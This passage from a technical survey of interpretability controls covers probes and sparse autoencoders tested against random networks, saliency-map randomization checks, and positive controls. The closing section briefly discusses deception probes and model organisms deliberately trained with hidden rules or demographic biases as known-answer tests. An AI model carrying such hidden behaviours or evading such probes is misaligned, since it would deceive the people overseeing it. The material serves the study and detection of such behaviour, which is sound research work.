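A low p-value still proves little. It shows only that the measure distinguishes a working language model from a random network, and nobody believes the two are the same. The measure might do this because of something uninteresting, such as larger activations. The p-value also doesn't give the size of the difference, so researchers often report Z, the gap between the real score and the average null score divided by the standard deviation of the null scores. If the null scores average 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002, a real score of 0.810 has a Z of 5 even though the gap is one percentage point, so it is best to report both Z and the gap.

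### Probes on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three ordinary probing experiments, each with 100 random networks. The first two use BERT, and the third uses Pythia-160m, a small open language model.

| | Film-review sentiment | Parts of speech | Place coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's input | Average activation over the text | Activation at each token | Average activation over a place name |
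| Prediction | Positive or negative | Grammatical tag | Latitude and longitude |
| Data | 1,000 sentences | 500 sentences | A published list of world places |
| Null | BERT with its weights reset at random | BERT with its weights reset at random | Pythia with random blocks and its trained embeddings |

In the sentiment experiment, probes on all twelve layers of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, which would usually count as success. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the gap grew towards the later layers.

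For parts of speech, accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier research had found. All the layers beat a baseline of always choosing the most common tag, but only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

The trained network outperformed the random ones most clearly in the coordinates experiment, which was scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. The embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. R² stayed somewhat higher with the trained blocks, and by the final layers the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

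A sentiment probe can work on a random network because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. The word "terrible" is mapped to an arbitrary vector, but that vector stays similar enough across occurrences for a probe to detect it. The average over a review therefore roughly encodes which words the review contains. Trained on enough labelled reviews, a probe can learn that the direction for "terrible" goes with bad ones. All the information about sentiment comes from the labels, and the network only has to keep the words distinguishable.

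The gap between the trained network and chance therefore reflects both what the network computed and what was already in the text. Comparing with a random network separates the two. For most claims about what a network has learned, the number to report is instead the gap between trained and random networks.

A layer may contain the information even if it fails to beat the random network. The paper warns against concluding otherwise from the parts-of-speech result. Much of the information about grammar is available from the tokens themselves, and random layers preserve it, so the trained layers contain it too. The test found no evidence that training had made this information easier to read. The paper suggests that a property which a linear probe can't get from the tokens would make a useful contrast. Sentiment that depends on negation or irony might qualify, since it is hard to infer from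 a list of words.

A correction for multiple tests wouldn't have ruled out the probes' success on random networks, because that success is a real effect with a different cause from the one researchers want to claim. The same paper also correlated activations from a random BERT with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, one direction at a time, and found scattered "significant" results. Those are chance findings, like the salmon's voxels, and a correction should remove them.

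### Control tasks and selectivity

Before these experiments, researchers had worried about a related problem, which is that a flexible probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with it by randomising the task and leaving the network alone. For a part-of-speech task with 45 tags, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might always be tag 17 and "run" always tag 3, whatever the sentence. The tags have no pattern, so a probe can do well only by memorising the tag of each word. They then defined

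selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The probes read activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one, so its extra capacity went mostly into memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units helped a lot, but dropout, a popular method that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, one probe scored higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

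Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

To look up the tag for "dog", a probe must first recognise "dog" from the activations, so control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by running a control task on a random model, where accuracy dropped substantially. A layer can therefore gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognise. This makes selectivity a much less reliable way to choose between layers, though it is still a good way to choose between probes on one layer.

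Two other papers tried to improve on this. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls. They were concerned with selecting a probe, though, and the two controls still support different claims about a network. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that must memorise a lot needs a longer message, so the method penalises memorising without tuning for selectivity.

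Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the whole worry. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. On their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between the activations R and the tags T:

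I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Any probe's errors give an upper limit on H(T | R), and so a lower limit on the information the activations carry about the tag. Better probes give tighter limits, so researchers should use the best probe they can build, however complex.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" replaces the control task with a control function, which strips the context from the activations and leaves only the identity of the word. Suppose part-of-speech tags carry 3.0 bits per word. If the best probe leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty with BERT's activations and 0.4 bits with word identity alone, the gain from context is (3.0 − 0.3) − (3.0 − 0.4) = 0.1 bits. BERT gave higher estimates than the control in only five of eleven languages. In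 a harder task, labelling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's estimates were higher in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Part-of-speech tagging is evidently a poor test of whether a model understands context, because most words can be tagged with hardly any.

The argument about mutual information is correct, but it applies to random networks as well as trained ones. Pimentel and colleagues point out that BERT almost certainly gives each sentence its own activations, so those activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same is true of a random network that keeps sentences distinct, so a perfect probe would score the same on both networks. Researchers usually probe a network to learn how easily a later layer could use the information, and a restricted probe is the right tool for that. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the field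 needs a formal definition of ease of extraction.

A claim that the network uses a property needs another control. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) introduced datasets for a task in which a model judges how one sentence relates to another. In one dataset, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still extract properties of this kind from the models, which shows that a property can be readable without helping the model with its task.

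### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, which might make them seem safer than probes. People usually judge them by how well their features can be described, and since there may be tens of thousands of features, a language model writes the descriptions. In a typical scheme, the model reads texts that activate a feature and describes the feature briefly. A model then receives this description and new texts with certain words marked, and judges whether those words activate the feature. The more accurate its judgements, the higher the feature's auto-interpretability score.

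Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the ordinary trained networks with four alternatives:

- networks with all weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals
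- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the networks as they were before training began
- the trained networks with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that "dog" was a different vector every time

They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The noise version scored close to chance. The three kinds of random network scored far closer to the trained network than to the noise, and their features often looked almost as interpretable as the trained network's. Reconstruction measures showed a similar pattern. Loss recovery was not useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text very poorly with or without its original activations.

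One example suggests why features from a random network can get high scores. The feature was active on the word "small", and the describing model wrote that it responded to adjectives of size. That description predicts the feature's activity well enough to score highly, even though the network has only given "small" a recognisable vector.

Heap and colleagues then looked for a measure that would distinguish the networks, and used entropy to calculate how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but tended to stay lower in the random networks. However, the noise version had the highest entropy and its features made no sense, so high entropy doesn't prove quality. Only the trained network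 had features that were both spread over many tokens and easy to describe.

Other results limit how far this finding extends. Heap and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used these scores to distinguish trained from random networks in single-layer models. In their own experiments, the random networks did relatively badly at the smallest sizes, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Another team found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that text is unusual because rare words tend to correspond to distinct meanings, whereas a useful chess idea such as a fork need not be rare. They tested one family of models on one body of text, and they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. Their results do rule out using a high average score as evidence that the features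 reflect learned computation.

The auto-interpretability score also doesn't reflect some differences in autoencoder quality. Very small dictionaries reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard ones but had similar scores. However, autoencoders trained on far too little text did score much worse in the later layers.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the autoencoder. An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder determines which features are active on a given input, and the decoder stores a direction for each feature, which it uses to rebuild the activations. The team made three baselines:

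- a frozen decoder, with random directions that never change
- a frozen encoder, with random weights that determine what each feature responds to
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions start at random and can move only a limited distance

Baselines came close to the fully trained autoencoder on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with single features (0.69 against 0.72), and matched it on editing (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test swaps feature values between entities such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing the model's answer about which language is spoken in Paris.

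These figures take the best baseline for each test, and the separate results are less uniform. The following are for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn evenly | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
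| Frozen decoder, directions drawn to resemble activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder, directions drawn evenly | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing separates trained from random dictionaries only slightly. Guessing scores 0.50. The trained autoencoder scored 0.221 above that, and the better frozen decoder scored 0.192 above it, or 87% as much. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the small gap to the size of the dictionary. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

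The results differ for editing, where the score is the average of how often the edit changed the intended fact and how often it left other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoders gained only about a quarter as much. On layer 19, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, probably because none of the edits did much.

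The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained one on editing, but it is doubtful whether it counts as random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of them could reach a given feature's exact direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a direction can be useful without being exact. A vector made of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction satisfies the limit, so it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. A typical random vector in this 2,304-dimensional space has a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder therefore has plenty of room to learn. However, tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the reachable similarity to about 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.681.

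Editing scores also depend on how the random directions are drawn. A frozen encoder scored 0.641 when its directions were drawn uniformly and 0.400 when they resembled real activations. With three training runs per version, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Saying that the frozen autoencoders "match" the trained ones therefore overstates the results as a whole, although many of the gaps are small.

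An autoencoder might represent a concept with several features together, in which case testing features one at a time would be unfair. Korznikov and colleagues therefore gave the probe five features. The fully trained autoencoders then beat the best baselines by 3.0% to 7.9%, depending on the model and layer, which the team considers marginal. They describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method. That seems right, since a new autoencoder that clearly beat the frozen baselines would have better evidence behind it than most have had so far.

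### When the null is badly matched

A bad null can make a worthless measure look good or a good one look worthless. Suppose a probe on layer 8 identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy, and the researchers claim that the trained blocks work out grammar from context. They might get these scores from three nulls:

- 15% with shuffled labels
- 91% with random blocks and the trained embeddings
- 94.9% with a checkpoint from nine-tenths of the way through training

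Shuffled labels fail the epidemiologists' second condition because they remove the easy route from words to tags along with the effect, so almost any network, even a random one, would score higher than this control. The late checkpoint fails the first condition because its blocks have probably already learned to use context, so the probe can't score higher than this control even if the claim is true. Only the random blocks lack the effect and keep the bias, and they show an increment of 4 percentage points.

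Both mistakes are easy to make with real data. If Heap and colleagues had used only the noise version as their null, auto-interpretability scores would have passed easily. The noise removed both learned structure and the fixed link between a word and its vector, and that link had produced the high scores.

Whether a null is appropriate depends on the claim being tested. In the coordinates experiment, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, so they are a fair test of whether its blocks improve its representation of geography. They would be a bad test of whether Pythia has learned any geography at all, because the embeddings already contain a good deal of geography learned in training.

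A null can also differ from the real network in unintended ways. Untrained networks often have weights of a different overall size from trained ones, which changes the size of their activations. Heap and colleagues therefore matched the mean and variance of the trained weights, and the matched networks resembled the trained one more closely than the untrained networks did. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls in epidemiology, points out that opposing biases can cancel and produce a reassuring result. For example, a random network might keep words easier to recognise than the trained network does, which helps a probe, but have smaller activations, which can hurt a probe that penalises large weights. These effects could cancel and give the two networks similar scores.

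Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, chose their controls more carefully than most. Their method sorts a model's features into named groups, such as "Texas" or "Austin". To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one US state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 state pairs. In their first negative control, they used random features from outside the groups, with the same number in each layer, and the model named the second state's capital 0.7% of the time.

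That null doesn't rule out the possibility that the grouped features just have more influence on the output than random ones. Birardi and Paulo therefore added a second null, which used the most influential features regardless of their names, up to the same total influence. It succeeded 4.2% of the time. They also searched for the best strength of amplification for both nulls, as they did for their own method. The match still wasn't perfect, since they used the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair in their method but only three draws in the random null, though a few extra tries are unlikely to explain the gap between 0.7% for the random null and 72.8% for the method. The method succeeded 77.8% of the time when the model had to name a book's author, but only 18.9% when it had to name a painter, against 1.1% for random features.

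With so many nulls available, researchers can easily find one that gives the answer they want. Bots and colleagues advise deciding in advance what will count as a null result. Researchers testing a network should also choose the null in advance. With only 20 random networks and a noisy probe, the minimum detectable effect may be large, so a small gap between the trained and random networks is weak evidence that training made no difference.

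## The weight-randomization test for saliency maps

The weight-randomization test is the best-known negative control in interpretability research. The experimenter replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers and checks whether its saliency maps change. A map that looks the same afterwards is probably insensitive to what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test and reported that some popular methods failed it. Other researchers then objected to the tasks, the similarity measures and how the weights were randomized. Most of their objections also apply to other negative controls.

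### The two tests

The main test resets the network in stages:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Reset the output layer to random weights and compute the map again for the same image.
3. Reset the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

In a variant, Adebayo and colleagues reset one layer at a time and left the others trained.

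For their second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Both networks have trained weights, but only the second learned the real relation between images and labels, so a map that is the same for both can't depend on that relation. Most later studies run only the first test, probably because it needs no training.

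The team used Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and reset it in 17 stages. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, and a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. They ran the label test only on the digits and the clothing.

They compared maps in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the pixels' values
- the same correlation after dropping the minus signs
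- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in each map (HOG)

A comparison of real saliency maps for 50 photographs with random noise showed what a low score looks like. All the average scores were within 0.005 of zero.

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's heat map.

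| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map broke into pieces | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Map still covered most of the digit | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | – | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs scrambled, outline kept | Signs scrambled, outline kept | Depends on the similarity measure |

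On the X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps from the trained and the random network looked almost identical. Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests, because its SSIM scores on Inception v3 were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed.

### Why the surviving maps look like edge detectors

An edge detector highlights sharp changes in brightness in a picture and uses no network. In a photograph of a bird, the sharpest edges often trace the bird, so the detector's output looks like a good explanation of the label "bird".

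Adebayo and colleagues show how edges can get into a saliency map with a network of one layer. A 3×3 filter with weights w slides over a grey image, each unit outputs zero if its result is negative, and the network adds up all the outputs. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

∂L/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where L is the network's output, k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. The gradient depends only on which nearby units are on. In a flat region they are all on or all off, so the gradient is constant.

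For example, an untrained filter might run along a long row of pixels with brightness 5 on the left and 1 on the right. Each unit adds its own pixel to the one on its right and subtracts the one on its left. Units in the flat regions give 5 or 1 and are on. The unit at the first dark pixel gives 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 and is off. The gradients along the row are therefore …, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 1, …, which differ from 1 only around the edge.

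The derivation applies to the plain gradient, which passed the test in deep networks, so it doesn't fully explain why guided backpropagation failed. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and that under some conditions it does so even when the weights are random.

Gradient times input keeps the outline for a simpler reason, which is that the input is one of the two factors. Here are four pixels, two of them black background, with two unrelated sets of random gradients:

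| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First random gradient | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| First map | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Second random gradient | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Second map | 0 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.9 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is 1 if the minus signs are dropped, because both maps then rank the pixels in the same order, and −1 if the signs are kept. Over many pixels with random signs, the signed correlation would average about 0. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs by random vectors and found that the input dominated in the same way.

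Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that their method passes if the signs are kept. Their objection is reasonable, because a negative value means that the pixel counted against the class. But a map that shows only brightness leaves out the signs, and that version failed the test.

### Tasks that leave the correct map unchanged

A negative control can expose a bad saliency map only if randomizing the weights would change the correct map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original tasks often don't meet this condition. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network covers the digit, but the correct map for a random network that responds to bright strokes might cover it too. ImageNet photographs also tend to show one centred object.

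In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the maps separately for each task t that the image x could belong to:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

S is the saliency map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. They built tasks for which the difference in brackets ought to be large, and tried plain gradients and guided backpropagation on each:

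- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a chosen group of five classes. It reached about 77%.

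On all three tasks, both methods gave different maps for trained and random networks. On the second and third tasks, the trained network's map highlighted the correct object.

An edge detector would have outlined both the digit and the added shape for every network, so guided backpropagation does depend on the weights. However, Yona and Greenfeld compared the maps by eye and reported no similarity scores. Their results also don't refute the earlier ones, because guided backpropagation may still produce the same map for a trained network and a random one on ordinary photographs, where people mostly use it. They conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods.

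### Noise scores well

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) begins with two conflicting rankings of saliency methods on three ImageNet networks. One ranking came from randomising the weights. The other came from blurring the patches that each map marked as most important and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient methods on the blurring test. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction's score back through the network layer by layer.

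They trace part of the contradiction to noise. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives 1.01/2.01 = 0.50, and a covariance of 0 gives 0.01/2.01 = 0.005. Binder and colleagues prove that, unless the maps are negatively related, the expected score is lowest when the covariance is zero. Random noise has zero covariance with everything. A "method" that ignores the network and prints noise would therefore pass with about the best score available. In a supplement, Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for squared error.

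Noise can improve a real method's result on this test. Suppose the meaningful parts of two maps correlate at 0.8, and unrelated noise makes up half the variance of each map. The full maps then correlate at only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Gradients in deep networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, so the plain gradient's good result may be partly due to its unreliability.

### Randomisation can leave much of the network intact

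Resetting the top layers leaves the lower ones trained. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output whatever the weights above them, so a correct map must still leave it out. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of the VGG-16 network, randomised the rest five times, and computed LRP maps. The outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stayed prominent throughout, while a lake and the grass stayed irrelevant.

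Strong activations also tend to stay strong through randomized layers. Suppose a random unit receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Using a formula they derive, Binder and colleagues show that when the stronger group's total is positive, the weaker group's total matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Regions that strongly activated the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the output of the random layers above it.

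Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged. Suppose a class has a score of 10, with 9 points coming through the skip connection and 1 through the layer. If randomising the layer turns that 1 into −0.5, the score is still 8.5, and the saliency map should hardly change. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. For one late layer, the LRP maps also barely changed, which was the correct result.

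A larger change in the map is therefore not evidence of a better method. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the map at all, not to rank methods. They admit that blurring patches is also an imperfect standard because it produces unnatural images, so the disagreement between the two rankings doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

### Images and text

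Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran integrated gradients on Inception v3 and on a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They computed each map with and without multiplying by the input's difference from the baseline. On images, removing this factor almost halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation. On text, the similarity fell to about zero with or without it. They explain that a word's embedding has no visible outline to preserve, and that summing the scores across the embedding's hundreds of dimensions lets positive and negative values cancel.

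They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation on text than on images, but they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text. The signed rank correlations in their appendix fell to about zero for both. The difference between images and text may therefore come largely from the measure, although the effect of multiplying by the input is real.

### Repairing the test

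Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix these problems, starting with noise. They added faint noise to the image 50 times, averaged the resulting maps separately for the trained and randomised networks, and compared the two averages. The gradient methods' similarity scores rose strongly, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, while those of guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise that averages out in this way explains only about a tenth of the gap.

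The second repair drops similarity altogether. It compares the complexity of the maps from the trained network and a fully randomised one:

score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the trained network's map, ê is the randomised network's map, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. If 80% of the trained map's pixels fall in one bin and 20% in another, its entropy is 0.72 bits. If the randomised map spreads evenly over four bins, its entropy is 2 bits, and the score is (2 − 0.72)/0.72 = 1.8. A positive score means the map became more disordered when the network was randomised. A map of pure noise should score about zero, since it is equally disordered before and after.

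Hedström and colleagues included random maps as a control. The complexity score always ranked these maps lower than the original test did, which is an improvement, but it didn't always rank them last. In some settings they ranked slightly above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient, and no method was best in every setting.

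They also scored the tests for reliability by checking whether the results stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. A perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the complexity test scored best in nine, the smoothed test in seven and the original in none. But their averages were close, at 0.65, 0.62 and 0.61, and many of the differences within combinations were within the margin of error.

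The order of randomisation made a bigger difference. Resetting a single layer at either end of the network reduced its ImageNet accuracy to chance, but the maps changed much faster when the team randomised layers from the input upward. Guided backpropagation's maps, which had seemed almost unaffected in the usual order, also changed. A drop to chance accuracy is evidently poor evidence that the network's internals have been scrambled. The maps from every method tested changed to some degree, so all the methods pass Binder and colleagues' yes-or-no version of the test.

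### How researchers use the test now

The weight-randomization test remains standard. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a check of fidelity to the model. But researchers still run it in very different ways, and almost any saliency method would pass some versions.

*LAYER* (2025), a study of back pain, reports a pass because average saliency fell when its authors randomised the network. An edge map multiplied by the size of the network's output could pass in the same way. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports a pass based on pictures of the maps.

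A saliency map can fail the test under one similarity measure and pass under another. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on medical images, the model's built-in maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would suggest failure. But the overlap between their top tenths of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for maps with no negative values. For example, two unrelated maps whose values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

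Other papers have addressed only part of the criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, but uses rank correlation without signs, to which the same proof applies. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and finds that the output of one of its own methods hardly changes, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Because all the lower layers are still trained, this could mean that the method is insensitive to the weights or that its output correctly reflects a mostly intact network.

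*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) is more convincing. Its maps resemble edge detectors, so there was a real chance they would fail the test. On 100 photographs, the regions selected before and after full randomisation overlapped by only 4%. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model's forecasts, has the best design of this group. It uses five random networks and compares the trained map with the randomised map, and each of these with the raw input. The comparisons with the input would reveal a map that mostly copies it.

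### Running and reading the test

A practitioner should compare the trained network with fully randomised copies, using at least five seeds and the same images and class. Full randomisation avoids leaving trained layers beneath the randomised ones. The practitioner can also reset layers from the input upward to find out which ones the map depends on. Some of the images should contain two objects, only one of which matters to the task, so that the correct map can differ between the trained and randomised networks.

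Keep the signs if they carry meaning. Before measuring squared error or SSIM, divide each map by the square root of its mean squared value, as Binder and colleagues recommend, because dividing by the maximum lets one extreme pixel rescale the whole map. Then report these figures beside the main result:

- at least two similarity measures, each with the value that unrelated maps would get
- the similarity of both maps to the input and to an edge detector's output
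- the correlation between the network's class scores before and after randomising
- the similarity between the trained network's maps for an image and for the same image with faint noise added

The last figure shows how similar two maps can be when nothing important has changed. Without it, readers could mistake a noisy method for one that is sensitive to the model's weights.

| Trained against randomised | Same network, faint noise | Reading |
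|---|---|---|
| Near chance | High | The map depends on the weights. |
| Near chance | Near chance | The map is too noisy for the test to count. |
| High | High | The map may be insensitive. Check whether the correct map should have changed. |

If a saliency map passes the test, we can say that it depends on what the network learned, but not that the highlighted pixels are the ones the network used. A lower similarity score also doesn't make one method better than another.

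Failing the test counts against a saliency method only if randomization changed the class scores and should also have changed the correct map. In that case, the method is unsuitable for debugging that network on that kind of image. If only the top layers were randomized, or the object filled the image, practitioners should repeat the test with all layers randomized and with two-object images before rejecting the method.

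## Positive controls: testing where the answer is known

If a probe finds no sign of deception in a language model, either the model is not deceptive or the probe missed the deception. The strength of this result as evidence against deception depends on how often the probe detects deception when it is present.

Suppose the prior probability of deception is 50% and the probe has a 5% false positive rate. If the probe detects 95% of real cases, a null result lowers the probability of deception to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95) = 5%. If it detects only 30%, a null result lowers the probability to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.95) = 42%, so we learn very little from it.

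Running the measure on positive controls, with the same settings, gives an estimate of that detection rate. Positive controls are hard to find because the correct answer for an ordinary network isn't known in advance. Researchers mostly build them instead, and what they know for certain about a control depends on how they built it.

| Source of the answer | What the researcher knows | What can go wrong |
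|---|---|---|
| Shortcut planted in training data | Which feature predicts the label | The model may have learned something else |
| Network compiled from a program | What every component does | The weights look nothing like trained ones |
| Network trained to copy a compiled one | Which components carry out the task | The network is small, and its training forced the circuit on it |
| Language model trained to have a hidden behaviour | What the model does, and when | Nobody knows how the model represents the behaviour |
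| Two models that differ in the property | Which model has more of it | The models may differ in many other ways |

### Planted shortcuts

A researcher might plant a shortcut by putting a small tag on every training photograph of a cow and on no others. A classifier can then recognise cows by the tag, and a good saliency map should highlight the tag. Adebayo and colleagues (2020, 2022) and Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested explanation methods with planted shortcuts.

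The training data guarantee only that the shortcut is available, so the researcher must first check that the model uses it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) does this with two rates. Its model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour, answer medical questions with a demographic bias, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. The rate r is the share of biased answers when the patient has the relevant feature, and r_c is the share when the same question leaves that feature out. If r is 0.90 and r_c is 0.10, the model relies on the feature. If both are 0.90, the model diagnoses arthritis just as often without the feature, so a measure that reports no reliance on the patient's sex is correct.

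Planting a rule can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues took 80 models from an earlier project, each of which used a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. These models scored only 85.7% as high as the original model on conversation, and their written reasoning scored 46.7% for resemblance to the original's. The team planted the same rules again with a gentler training method, which largely repaired the damage, and then tried nine interpretability tools on both sets of models.

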